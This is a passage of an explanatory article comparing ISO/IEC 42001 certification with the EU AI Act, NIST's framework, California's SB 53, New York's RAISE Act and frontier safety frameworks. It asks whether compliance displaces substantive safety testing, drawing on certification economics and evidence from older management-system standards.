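# Overlapping AI standards and whether compliance displaces safety work

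## What a management-system certificate does and does not certify

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. A company can hire an outside auditor to check its management against the standard and receive a certificate if it passes. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold one, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

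Many AI companies also deal with the EU's AI Act, a binding law, and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) separates these two and ISO/IEC 42001 by what they govern. The AI Act applies to AI systems and the companies that supply or use them. The NIST framework applies to how an organisation handles risk over a system's life, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation's management system. Much of the confusion about the value of a certificate starts with the term "management system".

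### Products, processes and management systems

An ISO or IEC product standard sets properties that a laboratory can measure on the product itself, such as how hot a hair dryer's casing gets. A process standard describes how to carry out a piece of work. ISO/IEC 5338, for example, sets out the life cycle processes of an AI system. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible, how people look for risks, what they record and how they correct mistakes. It does not set requirements for how safe the resulting products must be.

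ISO 9001 is the management-system standard for quality. A factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has a system for working out what its customers require and catching failures to meet those requirements, but the standard doesn't specify what the factory's goods must be like. ISO/IEC 27001 is the equivalent for information security. A certified company has a method for assessing threats to its information and choosing defences, but it may still have an unpatched server. Operators of industrial plant therefore also use IEC 62443, a set of technical standards covering system architecture, components and security levels.

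### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause numbers and titles as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, and much of the same wording, so a company that already runs one of those systems can extend it to AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow a plan-do-check-act cycle. Roughly, clauses 4 to 7 cover planning. The company works out its context and the boundaries of the system, assesses its risks, sets objectives, and provides people and money, while top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Under clause 8 the company carries out its plans. Under clause 9 it checks itself through measurement, internal audits and a review by top management, and under clause 10 it corrects the problems it found. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits these seven clauses into single checkable obligations, which yields 159 audit questions.

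The standard's AI-specific content is mostly in clause 6 and an annex of controls. India adopted the standard word for word, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) gives the full text. Clause 6 contains two assessments. In one, the AI risk assessment, the company identifies risks that could affect its AI objectives, estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, judges the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its risk criteria. The company writes those criteria itself. They must separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but no clause sets the threshold.

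In the AI system impact assessment, the company works out how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result, take it into account in the risk assessment, and repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. An annex of guidance suggests topics, including people's legal position, their physical and psychological well-being, and human rights, but a company need not justify departing from that guidance.

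Then the company chooses controls, which are specific measures, such as access rules or required assessments, meant to reduce risks. The standard includes a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. Annex A lists 38 controls under headings that include AI policy, data and suppliers. None is compulsory in itself. The company decides which controls its risks call for, checks its list against Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, and writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it has adopted and justifies each one it included or left out. It may leave out a control because its own risk assessment did not find it necessary. A designated manager then approves the treatment plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

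In 25 of the annex's 38 controls, the required action is wholly or partly to document something. A typical one, on testing, requires the company to "define and document verification and validation measures" and specify criteria for their use. A few controls require more than documentation. One requires the company to ensure that its data meet quality requirements, though the company also sets those requirements.

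Substantive safety work changes the probability or severity of harm, for example when a team discovers that a model gives real help to an attacker and retrains the model or withholds it. Documentation records such work. It can also influence later decisions, since a team that wrote down its release criteria in March may find it awkward to drop them in June. But a company can produce the record without doing much of the work, or do good work and record it poorly.

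### From scope to certificate

The company starts by choosing the scope, meaning the products, teams and sites that the certificate will cover. The scope can be narrow. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists two services in scope, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, so the certificate does not cover everything Microsoft does with AI.

Two further standards set the rules for the audit: ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs certifiers of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements it for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces both clause by clause. The standards put some limit on the client's freedom to choose a convenient scope. The certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant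 to the AI system, and that the client has assessed the points where the certified part depends on something outside it, such as shared computing facilities.

Before the certifier arrives, the company audits itself and top management reviews the results. The external audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mainly read the policy, the risk assessment and the design of the system to judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2 they interview staff, watch processes and go through records to confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The company knows the dates in advance and can object to individual auditors. The auditors work from samples, which leaves some uncertainty, and they have to tell the company so at the closing meeting.

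Auditors record a nonconformity when a company's practice falls short of a requirement. They class it as major if it puts in doubt whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. If the certifier cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it, so a company can receive its certificate with known minor faults still open.

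People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The auditors then return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, and carry out a full recertification audit in the third year. The certifier can suspend a certificate, for example when a client persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses an audit.

Outsiders learn little about the audit behind a certificate. Anyone who asks can find out whether the certificate is valid, which standard it refers to, its scope and where the certified company is located. The audit report goes to the company, and the certifier treats nearly everything else as confidential. The certificate must give the version of the statement of applicability behind it, but customers will usually have to ask the company which controls it left out.

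### Who checks the certifier

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and the companies they audit choose and pay them. Accreditation bodies check that these certifiers are competent and impartial. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the British Standards Institution became the first certifier to receive accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the United Kingdom's accreditor. The American accreditor ANAB's programme page, *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers, and India's NABCB (2026) requires compliance with both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006.

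The AI supplement appeared in July 2025, some nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, so any certificate issued before then was issued without it. The supplement (ISO, 2025) bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called. Before the certification audit, the certifier must ask whether the client intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it cannot audit adequately without the material, the audit has to wait; otherwise, it goes ahead without the material.

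Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training and some supervised auditing experience. Lead auditors should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, although three information-security audits are accepted instead for up to two years after the year of publication. The team as a whole must know about machine learning, impact assessment, data quality, bias and the technical side of whatever it audits. For a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, a certifier could read that last item as requiring someone who knows how to test such models for dangerous abilities. But that skill is not on the list, and one year of work with AI is little preparation for it.

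Corporate customers often also want a SOC 2 report, which contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls and is not a certificate. SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. The company describes its system and asserts that its controls meet a set of criteria for security and, if it chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An independent accounting firm then gives its opinion on that assertion, with qualifications if necessary. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and it lists the tests the accountants ran and the exceptions they found. The report is long, and companies normally share it only with customers and others who have a reason to read it. A careful reader can learn more about particular controls from it than from an ISO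 certificate. But the criteria are about handling data and running services reliably, so a clean Type 2 report is no better evidence than an ISO certificate that a model is safe.

### An impact assessment under audit

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model that falls within the scope of the developer's certificate. An auditor picks the model's impact assessment as a sample. The table lists what the auditor would look for.

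| Requirement | Evidence that passes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A process for impact assessments | A written procedure that names who assesses and when | Whether the procedure would catch the harms that matter |
| An assessment when significant changes are due | A dated assessment of the new model, finished before release | How hard anybody looked |
| Coverage of intended use and foreseeable misuse | An entry on misuse for cyberattacks, with its likely consequences | Whether the estimate is right |
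| Use of the result in the risk assessment | A matching entry in the company's list of risks, rated against its criteria | Whether the criteria are strict enough |
| Approval of the remaining risk | The designated manager's signature | Whether anyone should have accepted the risk |

A developer might rate a model's cyberattack risk "low" because the model failed to break into a practice network. The auditor interviews the tester, sees the log, confirms that the test took place and passes the file. But the tester may have given the model only one attempt and no tools. If the model would have broken in with more attempts and tools, it is dangerous even though everything the auditor confirmed is true.

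The developer could also have run an excellent test, found a serious risk, rated it as serious, judged it acceptable under its own criteria and had a manager sign. That file would pass too, while a team that forgot to assess a harmless translation model would receive a nonconformity.

An auditor can still challenge weak testing. The risk assessment process has to be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so an auditor who knows how to test models could ask why one attempt counts as valid. If the developer's own procedure prescribes ten attempts, making only one is a nonconformity. An audit team leader who finds signs of an immediate and significant risk must also report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. An audit can therefore reveal real danger, but whether it does depends on what the auditor knows and how demanding the company's own procedure is, which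 gives the company some reason to write an undemanding one.

Surve and colleagues invented an operator of autonomous vehicles, coded its audit record, and rated how mature each audited practice was given the risk involved. Of the audit entries, 89.9% conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those conforming entries reached high assurance (between 22.4% and 46.2% under other definitions of high assurance). Because the company is fictional and the researchers devised the maturity scale themselves, the figures can't be used to estimate how often real certified companies fall short. They do illustrate that a company can have a nearly clean audit record even though most of its audited practices don't reach high assurance.

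Each ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and a client may not use the certifier's mark in any way that suggests a product has been certified. AI products are certified separately under ISO/IEC 17065, although a product certifier can take an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating tests. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also contains a note that a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

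### Three separate questions

People who argue about certificates often treat three separate questions as one. The first is how the instruments interact, such as whether a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has thereby met any part of the AI Act, given that the EU has its own quality-management standard for that purpose. Answering this largely means comparing legal texts and standards. The second is whether certification changes what companies do, which is an empirical question and hard to answer because well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. The third is whether compliance displaces substantive safety work, which requires evidence about where staff time and management attention go. Getting certified could improve a developer's record-keeping and still take up weeks that its best testers would have spent on the next model.

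## How AI standards, laws and company policies overlap

A company that trains a powerful AI model and sells it in Europe and the United States may have to deal with seven sets of rules. Some are laws, some are voluntary standards, and one is the company's own policy. They overlap considerably, so companies want the work they do for one to count towards the others. Sometimes it does, but each set governs different things, and different people check compliance.

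| Instrument | What it governs | Who must follow it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system | Nobody by law, though customers may demand a certificate | A private certifier that the company chooses and pays |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation handles risk over an AI system's life | Nobody by law | Nobody, unless a customer or court takes an interest |
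| EN 18286, the European quality-management standard | The management system of a company that supplies AI systems | Nobody by law, but it is one way to meet a duty on suppliers of high-risk systems | Mostly the supplier itself, with national authorities able to intervene |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | The most capable general-purpose models and how their developers manage severe risks | Developers that signed it | The European Commission's AI Office |
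| California's SB 53 | Frontier models and the developer's published framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
| Frontier safety frameworks | The developer's own most capable models | The developer that wrote the framework | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |

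The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, explains why the two European rows are separate. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A high-risk system is one supplied for a sensitive use that the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. EN 18286 is for suppliers of high-risk systems, while the code is for developers of general-purpose models. A frontier developer could therefore follow EN 18286 fully without addressing its duties on biological weapons.

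The two groups of duties also have different dates. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

California's SB 53 grew out of an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, after which he convened a working group to craft a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in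 December 2025, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It is due to apply from January 2027.

Most of the companies concerned were already doing some of this. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* notes that 16 companies promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for severe AI risks.

### Shared wording and crosswalks

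ISO/IEC 42001 shares clauses with ISO/IEC 27001, so a company with an information-security certificate can reuse its procedures for internal audits, document control and management reviews with few changes. It can reuse less of its risk assessment, because identifying who might steal the customer database does little to show whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one instrument with the corresponding parts of another. NIST publishes some, and consultants publish many more. They meet a need. Dhiman describes companies in which the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001, the engineers use the NIST framework and the lawyers read the AI Act, and each group keeps its own inventory of AI systems and list of risks.

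Dhiman complains that crosswalks make the instruments look interchangeable. For a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, a crosswalk might pair the risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 with the risk-management system that the AI Act requires, since both involve assessing risk. A reader could wrongly conclude that both give the same result. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company applies its own criteria and may rate the tool as low risk. The Act classifies the tool as high-risk regardless of that rating, because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses.

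Dhiman proposes that companies keep one library of controls and evidence but record a separate risk judgment for each instrument. This seems sensible, but as Dhiman acknowledges, it is still only a design and has not had a long-term trial in a real company.

### Presumption of conformity

EU law links standards to legal compliance much more strongly. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

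The European Commission set out the steps for creating a harmonised standard in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard. Commission staff attend the meetings but do not write the text. They review the final draft, and if they approve it, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Following the standard creates no presumption of conformity until that reference is published. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service, states the same condition.

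EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to be adopted and take legal effect. Its full title is "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes" (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology rules, reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

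At least one seller, the United Kingdom's national standards body (BSI), overlooked the difference between those dates. On 23 July, its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the British edition as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The edition did not provide that presumption until nearly three months later. The mistake probably did buyers little harm, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

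The presumption is still narrow because EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system. Suppliers also have duties on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and a good quality-management system doesn't prove that they have met those. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

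Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow, because the Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems. Until one exists, the AI Act lets them rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption

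The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal. It could have asked for a European version and cited that, but its officials assessed whether the standard could cover Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. They told the Ombudsman that they had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, which a company judges against its own objectives and criteria. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, combined with the severity of that harm. Organisations adopt ISO/IEC 42001 to manage their AI work well and keep improving, while Article 17 of the Act is meant to ensure that each high-risk system a supplier sells complies with the law.

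Suppose a tool that sorts hospital patients by urgency works less well for older people. A certified supplier must record and consider the effect on patients. If its own criteria allow it, the supplier may then accept the remaining risk because fixing the tool would delay a profitable launch, and an auditor could pass that file. Under the Act, the supplier must reduce the risk to patients to an acceptable level before it sells the tool, even if that delays a profitable launch.

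A supplier that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can keep its audit programme, its training records and much of its document control. It still has to redo its risk analysis around harm to people, add procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities, and show how it will keep each product compliant after sale. CEPA expects companies to adopt both the ISO standard, because customers around the world recognise it, and the European one, for its legal effect. CEPA argues that large companies can handle the duplication, while small suppliers may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

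### Safe harbours and procurement

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Colorado's 2024 AI act had one that named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A company that had discovered and corrected a violation could use compliance with them as part of its defence. Articles about the commercial value of ISO/IEC 42001 often mention this provision, but Dhiman notes that Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, so the original text is no longer a good reason to buy a certificate.

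Texas has a narrower provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly count as such a framework, but a certified company must still have found the violation itself. The act mostly covers people who build or use AI intending to cause particular harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully, so it has little to do with a developer that carelessly releases a dangerous model.

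Buyers give voluntary standards and frameworks force even where no law requires them. Dhiman reports that US agencies increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline when they buy AI, and companies ask their suppliers for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The buyer still has to check that the certificate's scope includes the product.

### Laws that make a company's own policy binding

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't specify which standards, or how closely a developer should follow them. One company can cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while a rival describes something quite different, and both may comply.

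A developer must follow the framework it writes and publishes. If it breaks the framework or makes misleading statements about it, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its existing voluntary policy on severe risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it kept. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law, and lists cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control of an AI system among the risks the framework covers. The framework also describes how the company would reduce those risks and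 respond to an incident.

Anthropic probably has two documents about much the same dangers because they have different legal consequences. Any sentence in the compliance framework could end up in front of the attorney general, so lawyers will want the framework to include only commitments that the company is sure it can keep. More ambitious or experimental commitments are safer in a voluntary policy, which the company can revise as it learns. Hostility to the law seems a less likely reason, since Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, although it said it would rather have federal rules than a patchwork of state ones.

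This separation is useful because it creates a legal minimum that a developer cannot quietly abandon. But it also lets the developer keep its strongest promises in the document that is harder to enforce, and outsiders have to read both documents to find out which promises those are.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. The draft is based mainly on the EU code but also uses features common to existing company policies. METR warns that it may not fully satisfy the code. Still, that one document could draw on both sources suggests that the companies' policies and the European requirements are similar in substance.

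### One safety test, five files

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model it is about to release could help someone make a biological weapon. Its testers ask the model expert questions, compare how far novices get with and without it, and try to defeat its safeguards. The developer must then use the results under five instruments. EN 18286 is not one of them because it covers high-risk systems, and the developer in this example is supplying a general-purpose model.

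| Instrument | What the developer can reuse | What it must do afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Its own frontier safety framework | Test methods from earlier models | Run the tests, compare the results with its own threshold and decide on safeguards |
| EU code of practice | The results, the safeguard tests and the description of the model | Justify to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators |
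| SB 53 | The results and the release decision | Publish a summary that leaves out anything useful to an attacker |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The test log and the release decision | Write an impact assessment, update the list of risks and have the designated manager accept what remains |
| NIST framework | Nearly everything | Match the work to NIST's suggested actions, if it wants to |

These documents define risk somewhat differently. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of several listed ways, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. The EU code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model that is unusually good at manipulating people at scale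 therefore needs an assessment under the EU code that SB 53 may not require. NIST's profile for generative AI covers twelve risk areas, including information about weapons and more ordinary problems such as made-up facts.

The EU GPAI Code of Practice and ISO/IEC 42001 also differ in how they assign responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide how to divide the work, so an organisation chart that satisfied an ISO auditor may leave one of the Code's four responsibilities unassigned.

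Most of this extra work is writing, approval and translation between definitions, not the testing that could reveal an unknown danger. If the tests were too weak, the same wrong result goes into all five files, and a developer that complies with five instruments may have properly tested the model only once. The main exception is the EU code's outside evaluators, who can run their own tests. The code lets a developer do without them in some cases, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

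### Why standards multiply

The largest recent count of AI security bodies comes from Zenity (2026), a company that sells security products for AI agents. It maps 18 initiatives, including older bodies such as the Coalition for Secure AI and the Frontier Model Forum, although readers could easily take the article's opening to mean that all 18 are new. The opening says that at least six efforts launched between April and August 2026 and that the article maps "18 of them". Not all of the 18 write standards. One is a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and another is an alliance of outside testers. Only two or three deal with certification and compliance.

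Zenity's map is still useful for showing how rival sponsors produce rival projects. On 27 July 2026, Microsoft announced its alliance of outside testers and Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which does not include Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Seven of the eighteen initiatives work on the security of AI agents. One is Chinese, and the other six share several corporate backers but have no common working group. Google and Microsoft each belong to ten initiatives and Anthropic to eight, so ignorance of one another's projects can't explain the duplication. A large company can easily join many initiatives, and membership gives it some influence over whichever standard wins.

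Gaps in the law leave room for private standards. The United States has no general AI statute, and ISO/IEC 42001 came out before the AI Act became law. New laws also lead to new standards. The AI Act requires suppliers to reduce risks to an acceptable level but does not define "acceptable" in technical terms, so others had to write the technical detail.

Companies also want certification. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards gave his firm structure for managing risk while regulation struggled to keep up with the technology. A certificate also reassures corporate customers who can't assess a supplier themselves, and it gives standards bodies and certifiers a product to sell. BSI certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, sells the British edition of EN 18286, and ran a webinar on how the two standards relate (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli's *EN 18286*, 2026).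 Such events help companies understand the overlap, but BSI has little reason to advise them to buy fewer of its products.

### When companies choose their certifier

The growing number of standards matters more because companies can choose among them. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed that kind of choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, the owner of a product or technology wants users to adopt it, but users can't judge its quality, so the owner goes to a certifier. Some certifiers care mainly about users, others give more weight to the owner's interests, and users know which are which. The owner therefore chooses the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade users.

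Suppose a product's value to buyers is its reputation score plus a hidden quality that only the certifier can see. The hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10. Buyers will accept a certified product if certified products are worth at least zero to them on average.

A firm with a reputation of −2 can pick a certifier that passes any product with a hidden quality above −6. The products that pass have an average hidden quality of +2, which cancels out the poor reputation, and the firm has an 80% chance of passing. A firm with a reputation of −6 needs a certifier that passes only products with a hidden quality above +2, so its chance of passing is 40%. In both cases, half of the products that pass are worth less than zero. Buyers break even on average, but a certifier that cared only about them would reject that half.

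So the model predicts that firms with strong reputations will choose lenient certifiers, that firms with weak reputations will need strict ones, and that owners will make more concessions, such as cheaper licences, when their offer is weak. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested some of this in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007), a study of bodies that mostly deal with technology. As predicted, they found that bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them.

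Forestry partly fits the model. Environmental groups helped found the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993. The American timber industry's trade association then started its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which at first did not require outside audits. Many large American timber companies used the industry scheme. Home Depot needed the more credible certifier because activists had targeted it over its wood. In 1999 the retailer announced that it would give preference to certified wood, which then largely meant wood with the council's stricter label.

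But Overdevest, in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010), found that public comparisons between the labels made the industry scheme's rules stricter and closer to the council's. Lerner and Tirole's basic model leaves out this kind of pressure because it takes each certifier's leaning as given.

Evidence from coffee is less encouraging. Raynolds, Murray and Heller, in *Regulating sustainability in the coffee sector* (2007), compared five labels, including Fair Trade and Rainforest Alliance. They argued that labels that try to raise expectations face a growing challenge from labels that merely uphold current standards, and they wanted public regulation to work alongside the private schemes. Competition between labels can raise or lower standards, and in forestry the improvement depended on campaigners who read the rules and publicised the differences.

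AI certification lacks some of the conditions that protect buyers in the model. Many certifiers award the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and customers can't easily tell whether the certifier was strict or lenient. Accreditation is supposed to keep differences in strictness small. Most people at risk from a catastrophic failure are also not customers, so even well-informed customers might not insist on the strictness that everyone else would want.

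### Who writes the European standards

The membership of JTC 21, the committee behind the AI Act standards, is disputed because CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 people who said online that they were involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143.

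The Commission has given two rather different accounts of who takes part. In written answers to the campaigners in January 2025, which they published (European Commission, 2025), it said that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and that this was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that many more experts in fundamental rights were taking part than for other product safety laws. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts.

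The later figure comes from a questionnaire that a task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate and did not explain who counted as independent, a label that could include consultants with corporate clients. The campaigners' figure could also be biased, since people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may be more likely to work for companies. Neither figure is a full count, and the Commission admits that it has no official statistics and that the membership list doesn't give professional affiliations.

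Numbers are also a poor guide to influence. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can determine how the draft is framed. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands to give very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. However, the convenor of the working group responsible for the quality-management standard comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. The EU also funds some of the companies' opponents, giving consumer representatives an average of €1.37 million a year and trade unions €366,000 for their work on standards of all kinds.

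The Commission argues in its defence that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes expertise that industry has, and that companies are the main users of the result. This argument is persuasive for questions such as how to measure a system's accuracy or test it against attack, but much less so for how much bias is acceptable. A company's engineers know no more about that than anyone else, and their employer may gain from a lenient limit.

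Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global players would like European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. The Commission went against that preference when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, since many of them had already paid auditors to certify that they met that standard.

The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy of the process. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she suggested that the Commission press the standards bodies to be more open.

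## Whether certification changes behaviour: quality, environmental and workplace-safety standards

If mostly careful companies apply for certification, buyers can use certificates to find them, even if getting certified changed nothing at those companies. But whether certification reduces harm depends on whether it makes companies more careful than they would otherwise have been. ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent for there to be much evidence on this. The evidence is better for the older standards for quality, environmental management and workplace safety, because researchers can link lists of certified sites to years of injury and pollution records.

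### Selection and treatment

Suppose 6% of workers at certified firms have an accident in a given year, compared with 10% at uncertified firms. Suppose also that the certified firms already had newer machines and stricter supervisors, so their rate would have been 7% even without certification. Certification then explains only one percentage point of the four-point gap.

That one point is the treatment effect, the change that certification itself causes. The other three are the selection effect, the difference that would have existed anyway. In general:

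observed gap = treatment effect on the certified + selection effect

Y₁ is a firm's accident rate with a certificate, and Y₀ is its rate without one. C is 1 for firms that certify and 0 for firms that don't, and E denotes an average.

E[Y₁ | C=1] − E[Y₀ | C=0] = (E[Y₁ | C=1] − E[Y₀ | C=1]) + (E[Y₀ | C=1] − E[Y₀ | C=0])

With the numbers above, 6 − 10 = (6 − 7) + (7 − 10). Researchers can observe the 6 and the 10, but every study has to estimate the 7, because it is the rate that certified firms would have had if they had not certified.

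Selection can also work the other way, because a firm with a bad record may want a certificate to reassure its customers. If the certified firms would have had a rate of 12% without certification, the same four-point gap would understate a six-point improvement.

Researchers mainly use three methods to estimate how certified firms would have performed without certification. In matching, they pair each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past accident rate. This removes differences that appear in the data, but not unrecorded ones, such as a new director who cares about safety.

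A difference-in-differences study compares changes over time at certified and uncertified firms. If the injury rate fell from 8% to 6% at certified firms and from 11% to 10% at uncertified ones, the estimated effect is a reduction of one percentage point. Any fixed difference between the groups cancels out, and so does anything that affected both equally. But the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. If a new director applied for the certificate and also replaced old machines, the estimate will include the effect of the new machines. Firms also often prepare for months before an audit, so a study whose "before" period includes those months will miss some of the improvement.

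An instrumental variable is something that pushes some firms towards certification but has no other connection to accidents. A foreign customer's sudden demand for certificates from its suppliers might qualify. This method can deal with hidden differences such as the new director, but researchers can't fully test whether the push affects accidents only through certification. It also estimates the effect only for firms that got certified because of the push.

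### Workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was a widely used management-system standard for workplace safety and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) estimated separately whether safer workplaces were more likely to become certified and whether certification made them safer. They linked certification records from some of the world's largest certifiers to workplace-level injury data collected by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics between 1995 and 2016. Company-wide data would have been less useful because a company may certify only one of its factories.

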